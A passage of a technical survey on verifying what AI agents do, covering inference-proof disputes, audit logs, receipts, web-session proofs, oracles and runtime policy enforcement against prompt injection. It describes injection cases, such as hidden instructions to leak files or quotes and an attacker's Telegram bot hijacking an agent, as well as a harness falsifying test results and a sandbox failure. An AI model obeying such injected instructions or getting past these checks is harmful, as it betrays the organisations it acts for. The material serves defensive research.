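During the run, the provider hashes each intermediate result, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and publishing its last hash, the root, commits the provider to all the intermediate results. A challenger who reruns the model and gets a different answer compares intermediate results with the provider at the halfway point. If they match, the disagreement began later; otherwise it began earlier. The two sides keep halving the disputed part until they reach a single step where they agree on the input but not on the output. A referee then reruns only that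 step.

A 1,000-token reply from a model with 64 layers takes 64,000 layer computations. Sixteen rounds of halving narrow a dispute over the reply to one of them. In a 32-billion-parameter model, that one layer still contains about 500 million weights, but further rounds can narrow the dispute to a single small sum. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* uses a similar search for training, where an auditor retrains the model and finds the step at which the trainer's weights diverge from the auditor's.

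A challenger needs the model's weights and the full prompt to rerun the computation. Outsiders don't have the weights of most commercial models, so they can't challenge the results, and giving them the prompt would reveal the company's instructions to its agent. A seller who can't rerun the model therefore has to rely on another party with the necessary access to check the computation.

Someone also needs a reason to check, a problem that *VeriLLM* (2025) calls the verifier's dilemma. If a check costs *c* and a successful challenge earns a reward *R*, checking pays only when the probability of cheating is above *c*/*R*. If a check costs 2 cents and the reward is $10, the threshold is 0.2%. When providers cheat less often than that, challengers lose money and stop checking, which makes cheating safe again.

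### Why honest machines get different results

A rerun settles a dispute only if two honest parties get the same result, and with ordinary models they often don't. Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. Subtracting 1,000 before adding 4 gives 4.

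A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip and on the *kernel*, the small program that performs the operation. The order can also depend on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time, so the same prompt can give different results even on the same machine. The differences are usually tiny, but when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one the model outputs, and therefore the text that every later token is based on.

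*Deterministic kernels* avoid this by always adding in the same order, however many requests the server handles. Both parties need kernels that follow the same order, so they may have to use the same type of GPU. Integer arithmetic is easier to reproduce, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available space. With one request at a time, Solberg's integer software generated 27.5 tokens per second, slightly more than ordinary 8-bit serving at 25.3. With 32 requests, it reached only 79% of the ordinary speed, and it took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

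The alternative is to accept small differences up to a tolerance. This works with ordinary software and mixed hardware, but a dishonest provider can exploit the tolerance. It could choose between two almost tied tokens by changing a result by slightly less than the limit. A compressed model may also differ from the original by little more than two honest machines differ from each other, which leaves only a narrow range of tolerances that would accept the honest machines and reject the compressed model.

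### Fingerprints and random audits

Fingerprint methods depend on finding such a tolerance. While the model runs, the provider records a compact summary of its *activations*, the intermediate numbers inside the network. An auditor with the weights later runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the summary. This is faster than generating the text because the auditor has all the tokens and can process them together.

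Ong and colleagues built TOPLOC, a fingerprint of a model's activations that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing the activations themselves would take about 1,000 times as much space for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In their tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the provider and the auditor used different types of GPU. Lowering precision is a common way to compress a model, and the change is hard to detect because the compressed model closely resembles the original.

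A matching fingerprint shows that the named model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate a reply with a cheaper model, then run it once through the named model to produce a genuine fingerprint. This would still save money, because processing existing text is cheaper than generating it. To catch this, the auditor also has to check whether the named model would have generated those tokens, which is simple if the model always outputs the most likely token or samples with an agreed random seed.

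An auditor can catch a provider substituting a cheaper model without checking every response. Suppose the provider uses the cheaper model for 5% of responses, and the auditor checks a random sample with a test that is always correct. One check misses the substitution with probability 0.95, so 60 independent checks all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of catching the provider. If only 1% of responses come from the cheaper model, a 95% chance requires 299 checks.

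Imperfect tests change these numbers substantially. If each check detects a substituted response only half the time, the probability of catching the provider in 60 checks falls to 78%. If each check wrongly flags an honest response 1% of the time, an honest provider has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once in 60 checks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post about agreements between rival states, argues that random sampling works well against a cheat who fears exposure, because catching one violation is enough. But a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a fault, so cheats can blame malfunctions, but an agreement that treats every malfunction as a violation will soon collapse. A sensible auditor would repeat a failed check, preferably on different hardware, before accusing anyone.

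Sampling also offers little protection for a single valuable response. If an auditor checks 5% of responses, a provider that forges only the final purchase order has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The seller should therefore always have that response checked and sample only routine messages. The auditor should choose the samples after the provider has committed to its responses, so that the provider cannot reserve the good model for audited requests.

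Random checks can also reduce the computation that proofs require. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values, then opens only those on a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. The protocol does not provide near-certainty, because a false value outside the opened path goes undetected.

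*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random selection of layers and reports one run on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The protection depends on how the provider cheats. That model has 80 layers, and a substitute model with different weights in all of them would fail the check at any sampled layer. A provider that wants to force a particular answer could instead alter the result of a single layer, which a check of eight random layers would catch only 10% of the time. The provider must also be unable to predict the selection. Otherwise, it could make harmless changes and try again until the sample leaves out the altered layer.

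### How the methods compare with hardware attestation

| Method | Extra cost | Delay | Privacy | What the seller has to assume | Largest practical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Below 10% on one GPU | Under a second per request after startup | Hides data and weights from the host | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access are honest | Overheads measured mainly on models that fit on one GPU |
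| Cryptographic proof | About 40 to 95 times ordinary inference | Minutes | FlashProve hides the weights; Sable leaks some information | The cryptography and the verifier's software are sound | 400 billion parameters, with 17 billion in use per token |
| Rerun after a dispute | Hashing and deterministic software, plus a full rerun per challenge | The whole challenge period | Challenger sees the prompt and weights | At least one capable challenger checks | Any model the challenger can run |
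| Fingerprint with random audits | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a fast rerun per audit | None for the reply, but detection comes later | Auditor sees the prompt and weights | The auditor is honest and the provider cannot predict the audits | Any model the auditor can run |

If the company runs its agent on its own server, a cryptographic proof is the seller's best option, because the company could forge an attestation report and the seller may not be able to rerun the model. Proving only the purchase order would cost a few cents and delay a shipment by minutes. If the agent runs in a neutral data centre, attestation is far cheaper and also covers the program around the model. Audits suit a marketplace that can check the same providers over many transactions and exclude those it catches cheating.

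### A correct computation can still produce a wrong answer

Like attestation, these methods cannot show that a model's output is right. They can show only, with varying certainty, that a particular model produced it. A proof of inference also covers only the model's text, so it does not show that the program around the model carried out the tool call in that text, or that it made no other calls.

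o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, a post by a company that develops cryptographic proofs, calls the attempt to prove that a model made a good decision "a dead end", because nobody can prove a judgment call. It recommends treating the agent as untrusted and proving that a checkpoint outside the model compared each action with rules that a person had approved. For the server purchase, such a proof could show that the payment program checked the running total against $10,000 before paying, even if the agent had chosen a bad seller.

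## Evidence of what the agent did in the outside world

Even if proofs cover both the model's request to pay the seller $9,500 and the payment program's check of the limit, they do not show that the seller received the money. The bank might have rejected the payment, or the account might belong to someone else. Similarly, a booking request does not show that a room was reserved, and a shipping notice does not show that the servers arrived. These events happen in other organisations' systems and warehouses, so evidence of them has to come from records. How much a record proves depends mostly on who wrote it and who could have changed it afterwards.

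### A log that reveals later changes

Suppose the company's agent logs the server purchase. In a *hash-chained* log, each entry's hash covers its text and the previous entry's hash: *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 Seller offers four servers for $9,500 | 0000 | 7c1e |
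| 2 | 10:05 Agent orders four servers for $9,500 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 10:06 Agent requests a transfer of $9,500 to the seller | b94a | 2f60 |

After the servers arrive, the company changes "four" to "five" in entry 2 so it can complain about a missing server. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets e3d7 instead of b94a. The company could write e3d7 into the log, but then entry 3's hash would no longer match, because it was computed from b94a. If the company recomputes that hash too, the chain no longer ends in 2f60.

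The auditor can detect this last change only if they know that the chain used to end in 2f60. If the company holds the only copy, it can quickly rewrite all three entries and present a consistent chain. Signing the entries doesn't help, because the company also holds the signing key.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the agent never logged. If the agent had placed another order at 10:04 without recording it, the three entries would still verify.

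In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the coding agent aider by adding a hash chain to the log kept by its *harness*, the program that runs the agent's loop. They made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. Logs can also have gaps without tampering. The harness SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. It rejects any reply with more and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its log lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness.

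Careful reading reveals only some of the false entries. The best of three AI reviewers detected 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. Panels of three people detected 37% of altered records.

A second log, recorded from outside the harness, worked much better. Dai and colleagues used it to record the harness's traffic with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed, then compared the two logs in both directions. With comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Recording both model traffic and programs mattered because, when the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it, the log of model traffic contained the same false result, but the log of programs still showed the failure.

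The method assumes that whoever keeps the second log is honest. In the server purchase, the company would keep that log, so the seller needs a copy the company cannot alter. The model provider may have one. In one set of runs, its stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the second log exactly.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose the company claims that every order its agent placed stayed within the limit. Its own log can never establish this, because the log would look the same if the agent had left out an order that broke the limit. One reliable record of a larger order, however, is enough to refute the claim. In an example by Zhao, a signed log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four. The mismatch shows a gap between the records but not who sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account.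 The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Witnesses and public logs

The simplest protection against a full rewrite is to give the latest hash to someone else. The seller could keep a copy of 2f60, or the company could publish it on a blockchain, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes. The entries can stay private, since the hash alone shows that the log existed in that form by the time the hash was shared. The hash doesn't show that the entries are true, and the company can still choose what to log.

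A *transparency log* provides this protection for many parties at once. It is a public list that its operator can only add to, arranged as a Merkle tree. Independent witnesses sign each new root after checking that the new tree still contains all the old entries. The operator would need the witnesses' help to show the seller one history and a court another. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes.

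Such a proof does not show that a search returned everything. If the log holds 20 entries about the company's agent and the log's operator returns only ten, all ten will still verify. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) suggests that users who need the complete set download the whole log or have the same entries published in several logs.

### Receipts from the receiving side

Omissions are harder to hide if the service that receives a request also records it. Figuera designed the Sello protocol for this purpose. If the seller used Sello, the purchase would work as follows.

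1. The company gives its agent a signed authorisation token that contains the company's public encryption key.
2. The agent presents the token with its order, and the seller's system checks it.
3. The seller's system writes a receipt with hashes of the order and the reply, encrypts it so that only the company can read it, and signs it.
4. The seller publishes the receipt in a transparency log, where the company can find it by the token's hash.

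The agent never holds the seller's signing key, so even an agent under an attacker's control cannot forge a receipt or remove one from the log. If someone steals the seller's key and backdates a receipt, Sello relies on the time the log added the receipt, not the date written on it.

In Figuera's tests, which used a simulated log on a laptop, creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Adoption is a bigger problem than speed. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026, because services have no particular reason to issue receipts. The log doesn't record what an agent does through a service that issues no receipts, and a service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false one.

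Receipts are most convincing when they go against the signer's interest. A seller that signs a receipt for $9,500 gives up its claim to that money, so the company can rely on the receipt in a dispute. If the same seller signs a receipt stating that it shipped four servers, the company has only the seller's word, and a receipt from the carrier would be better evidence.

In most of the seven other schemes that Figuera compares, the agent's platform or a gateway run by its operator signs the receipts. Signet is the closest to Sello because the receiving server can add its own signature. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that issues receipts as QR codes. In tests, 94% still verified after passing through various channels, 97% did so after screenshots or cropping, and no forgery made with a wrong key passed. But these receipts contain a hash made with a secret key instead of a digital signature,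 so anyone with the key needed to check a receipt could also forge one. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) proposes a *Policy Decision Record*, a standard record of the rules under which an agent's transaction went ahead, but only as an item on a research agenda.

### Proving what a website returned

Few banks or carriers issue receipts of this kind, but nearly all have websites. The company could log in to its bank and show the seller a screenshot of the transfer, but anyone can edit a screenshot. A recording of the encrypted connection can also be faked. In *Transport Layer Security* (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, the company's browser and the bank share a secret key that each uses to authenticate its messages. The company can use that key to forge a reply that looks exactly like one from the bank.

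*Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), by TLSNotary, an open-source project that develops proofs of web sessions, explains that a witness has to take part during the session. If the seller is online, its own computer can be the witness, so the seller doesn't have to trust anyone else. If a court or a program will check the evidence later, a *notary* acts as the witness and signs a statement. Everyone who relies on that statement has to trust that the notary did not collude with the company to invent the session.

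One of several ways the witness can take part is *joint computation*, in which the company and the witness each hold part of the session key and encrypt the session together without revealing their parts. This prevents the company from forging the bank's reply and the witness from reading it. Afterwards the company reveals only selected details, such as the amount and the recipient but not the balance, with a zero-knowledge proof that they match the session. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and Malvai, 2019) introduced this approach, which was the first to need neither special hardware nor changes to the website.

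In *proxy mode*, the witness relays the encrypted traffic between the company and the bank and keeps a copy it cannot read. The company then proves that the traffic decrypts to the data the company presents. This takes less computation, but TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls the network between the witness and the bank could redirect the connection to a fake server.

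A TEE can replace the cryptography. A program inside the TEE logs in to the bank with the company's credentials, reads the page and signs the result. *πCreds* (2026) traces this design to a system called Town Crier. The table's times for the other two methods are for a 2-kilobyte reply and come from TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026).

| Method | What a later reader has to trust | Who handles the unencrypted page | Time |
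|---|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | The notary | Only the company | 3.6 to 15.5 s |
| Proxy | The notary and its network connection to the website | Only the company | 1 to 2 s |
| TEE | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access | The company's credentials and the page are both readable inside the TEE | Under 1 s in one payment service |

The payment service is Peer, which exchanges ordinary money for cryptocurrency. It moved from a proxy to a TEE in Amazon's cloud and cut the time for each check from about 30 seconds to less than one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) concedes that the move makes a false statement harder to produce, since Peer alone used to hold the signing key, but objects that users' credentials now leave their devices. TLSNotary admits that it is not neutral. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also favors joint computation when the stakes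 are high. A $10,000 order can wait 15 seconds, so joint computation with the seller as its own witness is the best choice here.

TLSNotary released its first beta in November 2026 and reports real-world use, but it is not yet generally available. The roadmap of PSE, the research group behind the project, lists support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused.

Web-session proofs can also show what a commercial model returned, which helps when its provider publishes neither the weights nor proofs of inference. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) built a trading agent that proves its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 through joint computation and fetches public market data through a TEE. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 when the model calls also went through a TEE. Across five models, the first proved call took 15% to 80% longer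 than an ordinary one. By the 32nd call, the time was two to nearly eight times as long, because each call repeats the whole conversation. The proofs rely on the provider running the model it advertises. The agent's host can also withhold decisions it dislikes or present an old proof again.

### The oracle problem

Suppose the seller proves that the carrier's website lists the order as delivered. The carrier may still have scanned the wrong parcel, or the parcel may not contain what the company ordered. A service that reports outside facts to a program is called an *oracle*, and the *oracle problem* is that a signature shows who reported a fact but not whether it is true. This is most dangerous when a program acts on the report without a person checking it, such as by releasing the company's money to the seller. Better cryptography cannot solve the problem, because the error occurs before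 anyone signs the report. The machine-checked proofs of Ciliberto and colleagues similarly depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does in the world.

One remedy is to require several reporters to agree. If each of five reporters is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least three are wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if all five read the same carrier's website, one wrong scan makes all five wrong. *Collusion Resistant TLS Attestation Protocols*, a thesis with a security proof and a partial prototype, applies the idea to notaries by requiring a minimum number of them to sign. This protects against a notary that invents a session, but the website itself can still be wrong.

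Reporters can also put down deposits that they lose for false reports. With a deposit *D* and a probability *q* of losing it, a bribe above *qD* makes lying profitable. If the deposit is $12,000 and the chance of losing it is 75%, the threshold is $9,000. A seller who would collect $9,500 for servers it never shipped could pay a $9,250 bribe and still gain. If the same deposit covers ten orders, the reporter can collect ten bribes and lose the deposit only once.

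Someone also has to decide whether a report was false. Many systems allow an appeal, as with a disputed computation, but a delivery can't be rerun, so a larger group or an arbitrator has to settle the dispute. An arbitrator could inspect the delivered servers, but the seller would have to wait for its money.

Attackers have found ways around these protections. In October 2022 a trader drove up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed more than $100 million from the platform Mango Markets against the resulting paper gains. The platform's price feed correctly reported the inflated price, so honest reporting did not prevent the attack. In March 2025 the prediction market Polymarket had a disputed bet on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. On appeal, holders of a token called UMA voted that it had, although the two countries had signed nothing. One large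 holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, tries to remove the reporter for one type of fact, the standing of agents and the marketplaces that admit them. In Kroehl's MolTrust system, both parties to a deal sign a record of it, and the system anchors the record on a blockchain. A planned addition would let anyone recompute from such data whether a marketplace had followed its own admission rules. The check has five conditions, including a minimum number of participants from independent groups and a cap on the weight of any one participant, which are meant to make it harder to sway the result with fake identities. By Kroehl's account, the identity system has run since March 2026 with a registry that one organisation still operates, and the recomputable check is only a published design. Recomputation would stop a registry from miscounting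 the records, but it cannot show that the records are true. If two colluding agents signed for a sale of servers that never took place, everyone who repeated the calculation would count it.

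## Stopping an agent from exceeding its limits

Records can show that an agent overspent, but only after the money is gone. To prevent overspending, software outside the model has to check each tool call before another program carries it out.

### One payment request, step by step

Suppose the company's agent has agreed to buy four servers for $9,500 and now requests the payment. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checking program that would handle the request as follows.

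1. The checking program receives the request before the payment program does.
2. It converts the request to a standard form and hashes it. Requests that differ only in the order of their fields or in stray spaces get the same hash, so a change of formatting cannot get a request past a rule.
3. It looks up the rules for payments and the current state, such as how much the agent has already spent.
4. It allows the payment, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. If no rule applies or the check fails, the payment does not go ahead.
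5. If it allows the payment, it signs a permit containing the request's hash. The payment program pays only when it receives a valid permit for exactly that request.

The table is based on invented rules. The agent may pay up to $2,000 at a time without asking, but a manager must approve anything larger. The total may not exceed $10,000, and every payment must go to an approved seller.

| Requested payment | Already spent | Approved seller? | Decision |
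|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $0 | Yes | Allow |
| $9,500 | $0 | Yes | Ask a manager |
| $1,500 | $9,000 | Yes | Refuse, because the total would be $10,500 |
| $1,500 | $0 | No | Refuse |

The program's record of the amount already spent has to be correct when it decides on a request. If two requests for $6,000 arrive together and the program checks both before recording either, each seems to fit within the limit, even if together they exceed it. The program therefore has to reserve the money for one request before it checks the next.

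Repeated requests are another danger, because an agent that gets no reply may try again. Faramesh executes each distinct request only once. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, the request did not run twice. Faramesh tells requests apart by their hashes, so a genuine second order for the same amount would need its own order number.

On an ordinary workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. None of 10,000 attempts to reuse a permit for a different request succeeded. These figures measure the mechanism, not the quality of the rules it enforces. Fatmi deliberately leaves open whether an action is a good idea.

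### Closing the other routes

The checking program is a reference monitor only if the agent has no other way to pay. One safeguard is *credential custody*, in which only the payment program holds the bank key. Because the agent never sees the key, an attacker who takes over the model cannot make it reveal the key or use the key elsewhere. Ciliberto and colleagues apply the same idea to documents. In their travel example, the enforcement program holds the family's passport, and the agent can only ask that program to send the passport somewhere.

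A *sandbox* restricts what the agent's own program can reach, such as files, other programs and internet addresses. For the server purchase, it could block every connection that doesn't pass through the checking program, so the agent could not enter a card number on the seller's website. Reid and colleagues recommend a list of permitted connections because a counterparty may try to move the conversation somewhere the company does not control. They cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which a prompt injection made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection, through which it accepted messages from the attacker's Telegram bot.

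Sandboxes are too coarse to be the only protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent leak confidential data in an email that looks normal. Blocking all email would prevent this leak, but it would also stop the agent from negotiating with a seller by email.

Programs that check an agent's actions also have gaps. FORGE (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026) checks tool calls and web requests made through two common Python libraries, but misses data that the agent's code sends over a raw network connection. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, *Progent*, 2025) can run as a separate program in front of an existing agent, but then it misses any tools built into the agent. A sandbox that blocks unchecked connections would cover many of these gaps, so the two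 kinds of protection work best together. Isolation can also fail, as it did during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

### Rules for individual calls

Progent's rules control which tools an agent can call and what values it can give them. A rule might allow the payment tool only for a particular account and for amounts up to $9,500. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

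A rule that fits one task is often wrong for the next, and few companies would write new rules for every purchase. Progent therefore has a language model draft the rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The rules may need to change as the agent learns more. Once the company has chosen a seller, for example, the agent should be able to pay only that seller.

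The language model can propose such changes after a tool returns a result, but the result may contain an injection. Progent therefore checks each proposal with an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they don't, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. For example, Progent would automatically apply a change that restricts payments to one seller, but adding the account number from a malicious web page would require approval.

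In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may lead Progent to loosen its limits. The solver detects this, but detection helps only if the person or program that receives the proposed change rejects it.

### Rules that take account of earlier steps

Whether a call is safe can depend on what happened earlier. An email to the seller may be harmless if the agent wrote it from a public price list, but not if it had just read the company's confidential budget. FORGE records each message, tool call and result in a graph that links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases, and can follow these links back through any number of steps.

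One rule from Palumbo and colleagues blocks a message from leaving the organisation if both untrusted and confidential material may have influenced it. They tested the rule by giving a GPT-4.1-mini agent a document with a hidden instruction to send top-secret files to an attacker. With only a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE enforcing the rule, it never sent them, and it still completed an ordinary email task every time.

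FORGE treats everything in the model's message history as a possible influence on its next output. If the purchasing agent had read the company's maximum price and then the seller's web page during a negotiation, the same rule would block every later email to the seller, including harmless ones. The company could avoid this by keeping the maximum price in the checking program and out of the agent's messages.

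### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Progent and FORGE check the model's requests after it has read untrusted text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) prevents such text from influencing the agent's plan. One language model makes the plan without ever seeing untrusted text, and a second model, which has no tools, reads that text.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the seller's latest quote and email the price to Dana in finance. The seller's email contains a hidden instruction telling the agent to send the seller all the competing quotes.

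1. The planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that finds the email, extracts the price and sends it to Dana.
2. A separate component, the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the email under a variable name and labels it as coming from the seller. The planning model never sees the text.
3. The second model reads the email and returns the price. The hidden instruction may mislead this model, but it has no tool for sending anything.
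4. The interpreter labels the price as derived from the seller's email. Before sending it, the interpreter checks where both the price and the recipient came from. The employee named Dana, so the message can go out.

The plan has no step that sends competing quotes, and the hidden instruction cannot add one because the planning model wrote the plan before anything read the email. CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than the accuracy of the data in them. The instruction could still make the second model return $950 instead of $9,500, and Dana would receive the wrong price.

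*Operationalizing CaMeL* also identifies the use of Python as a weakness, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for the purpose.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that is more flexible because it plans one step at a time. The planner sees trusted results directly, while FIDES stores untrusted ones under variable names. FIDES labels every piece of data for *integrity*, meaning whether an untrusted source could have influenced it, and *confidentiality*, meaning who may read it.

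When FIDES combines data, the result's label carries the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. A typical policy allows an important action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it, and allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

An agent's next step sometimes has to depend on untrusted text. For example, the purchasing agent should pay only if the seller's email accepts the offer. FIDES can use its second model to check the email and restrict that model's answer to "yes" or "no". Neither word can carry a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the planner see the answer. A misleading email could still produce a false "yes".

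FIDES also does not prevent others from inferring confidential information from the agent's behaviour. If the agent asks for a discount whenever a quote exceeds $10,000, the seller can work out its limit. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost any outside action after the agent had read something confidential.

### How well the defences work

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. To test a defence, researchers place malicious instructions in tool results, then count how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent still completes the user's task.

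Palumbo and colleagues compared several defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 949 attacked runs and 97 ordinary ones in each of five rounds. In every row of the table, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
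| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| A model selects the tools needed for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | Not reported |
| FIDES's policy, enforced by FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE's own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

FORGE's policy stopped about as many attacks as FIDES's and allowed almost twice as many tasks. FORGE's policy checks whether the user asked for an action and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. FIDES's policy blocks any important action once untrusted text has reached the agent, even if the text is unrelated to the action. The 0.9% for FORGE's policy includes attacks in which the agent requested the attacker's tool calls but FORGE blocked them all. Without those, the rate was 0.2%, and the remaining attacks affected only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. An attack that can make the purchasing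 agent recommend a bad seller may not need to trigger a tool call.

In these results, selecting tools in advance stopped most attacks with little downside. It would protect a purchasing agent less well, because the agent needs its payment tool and this method doesn't limit whom the agent can pay with it.

The 33.2% figure is for FIDES's policy running inside FORGE. Costa and colleagues got better results from the complete system. With GPT-4o, FIDES's completion rate across four environments ranged from 41% of tasks in travel to 59% in office, and no real attack succeeded. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policy averaged 8 percentage points less and completed only 20% of the Slack tasks. Without any policy, the ordinary agent completed between 70% and 99%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's travel result from 41% to 68%.

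Progent reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the tasks completed. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every loosening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool selection or prompt-based defences, with a modest loss of completed tasks.

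Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in Progent's tests and 25.2% in FORGE's, a larger difference than that between the two defences. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer ones resist injection better. Only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. Better models therefore leave fewer attacks for the defences to stop, but even a 0.5% success rate could be expensive for a company whose agent reads thousands of web pages.

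Newer models still break ordinary business rules even when nobody is attacking them. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. FORGE enforced rules such as those on refunds and cancellations, and when it blocked a call, it gave the agent the reason so that the agent could correct the call. On average, the models completed 81.5% of airline tasks correctly with FORGE, up from 74.7% without it, although Gemini did slightly worse. Enforcement made runs less than 7% longer. It can make an agent more useful when the rules describe how to do the job properly.

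### When a limit changes during a negotiation

A permission check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, so the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

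Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent seek confirmation immediately before it commits. As a similar safeguard, each Faramesh permit includes the version of the rules and a hash of the state that the checking program used. The payment program rejected all 50,000 test requests that were based on outdated versions.

Even a last-minute check can miss a change to the limit made between the check and the payment. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a method that blocks relevant changes to the limit, and to the other information the decision depends on, until the action is complete. Applied to the server purchase, the method has five steps.

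1. While the agent negotiates, trusted software records everything it relies on, such as the stock level, the seller's certificate, the spending rules and the manager's approval.
2. When the agent proposes an order, the software seals it together with this list and the approvals it requires.
3. Before placing the order, the software locks the listed records so that nobody can change them.
4. It checks the current data, rules and authority against the order.
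5. It saves the order and a receipt in a single database operation, then releases the locks. The agent treats the order as placed only after it has the receipt.

The check has to cover whether a certificate is still valid as well as whether it has changed, because its text and hash stay the same after the issuer revokes it. He and Yu therefore record the certificate's contents and its validity separately.

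The method has a strict version and a weaker one. Suppose the agent negotiated under the $20,000 limit, which the company has since cut to $10,000. Both versions would stop a $15,000 order. The strict version would also stop a $9,500 order, because a fact the agent relied on has changed. The weaker version could allow it, because it complies with the current rules. The weaker version suits a simple spending limit, but the agent's reasoning may be out of date in ways the rules don't cover. With a smaller budget, for example, the company might have preferred two servers to four.

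The prototype by He and Yu prevented every error they introduced in 28 test scenarios and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per action. The guarantee holds only if everyone who can change the relevant records respects the locks. This is simple inside one database, but an outside certificate issuer would have to either promise that a certificate stays valid until the order is complete or take part in the locking.

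### What a correctly enforced policy leaves open

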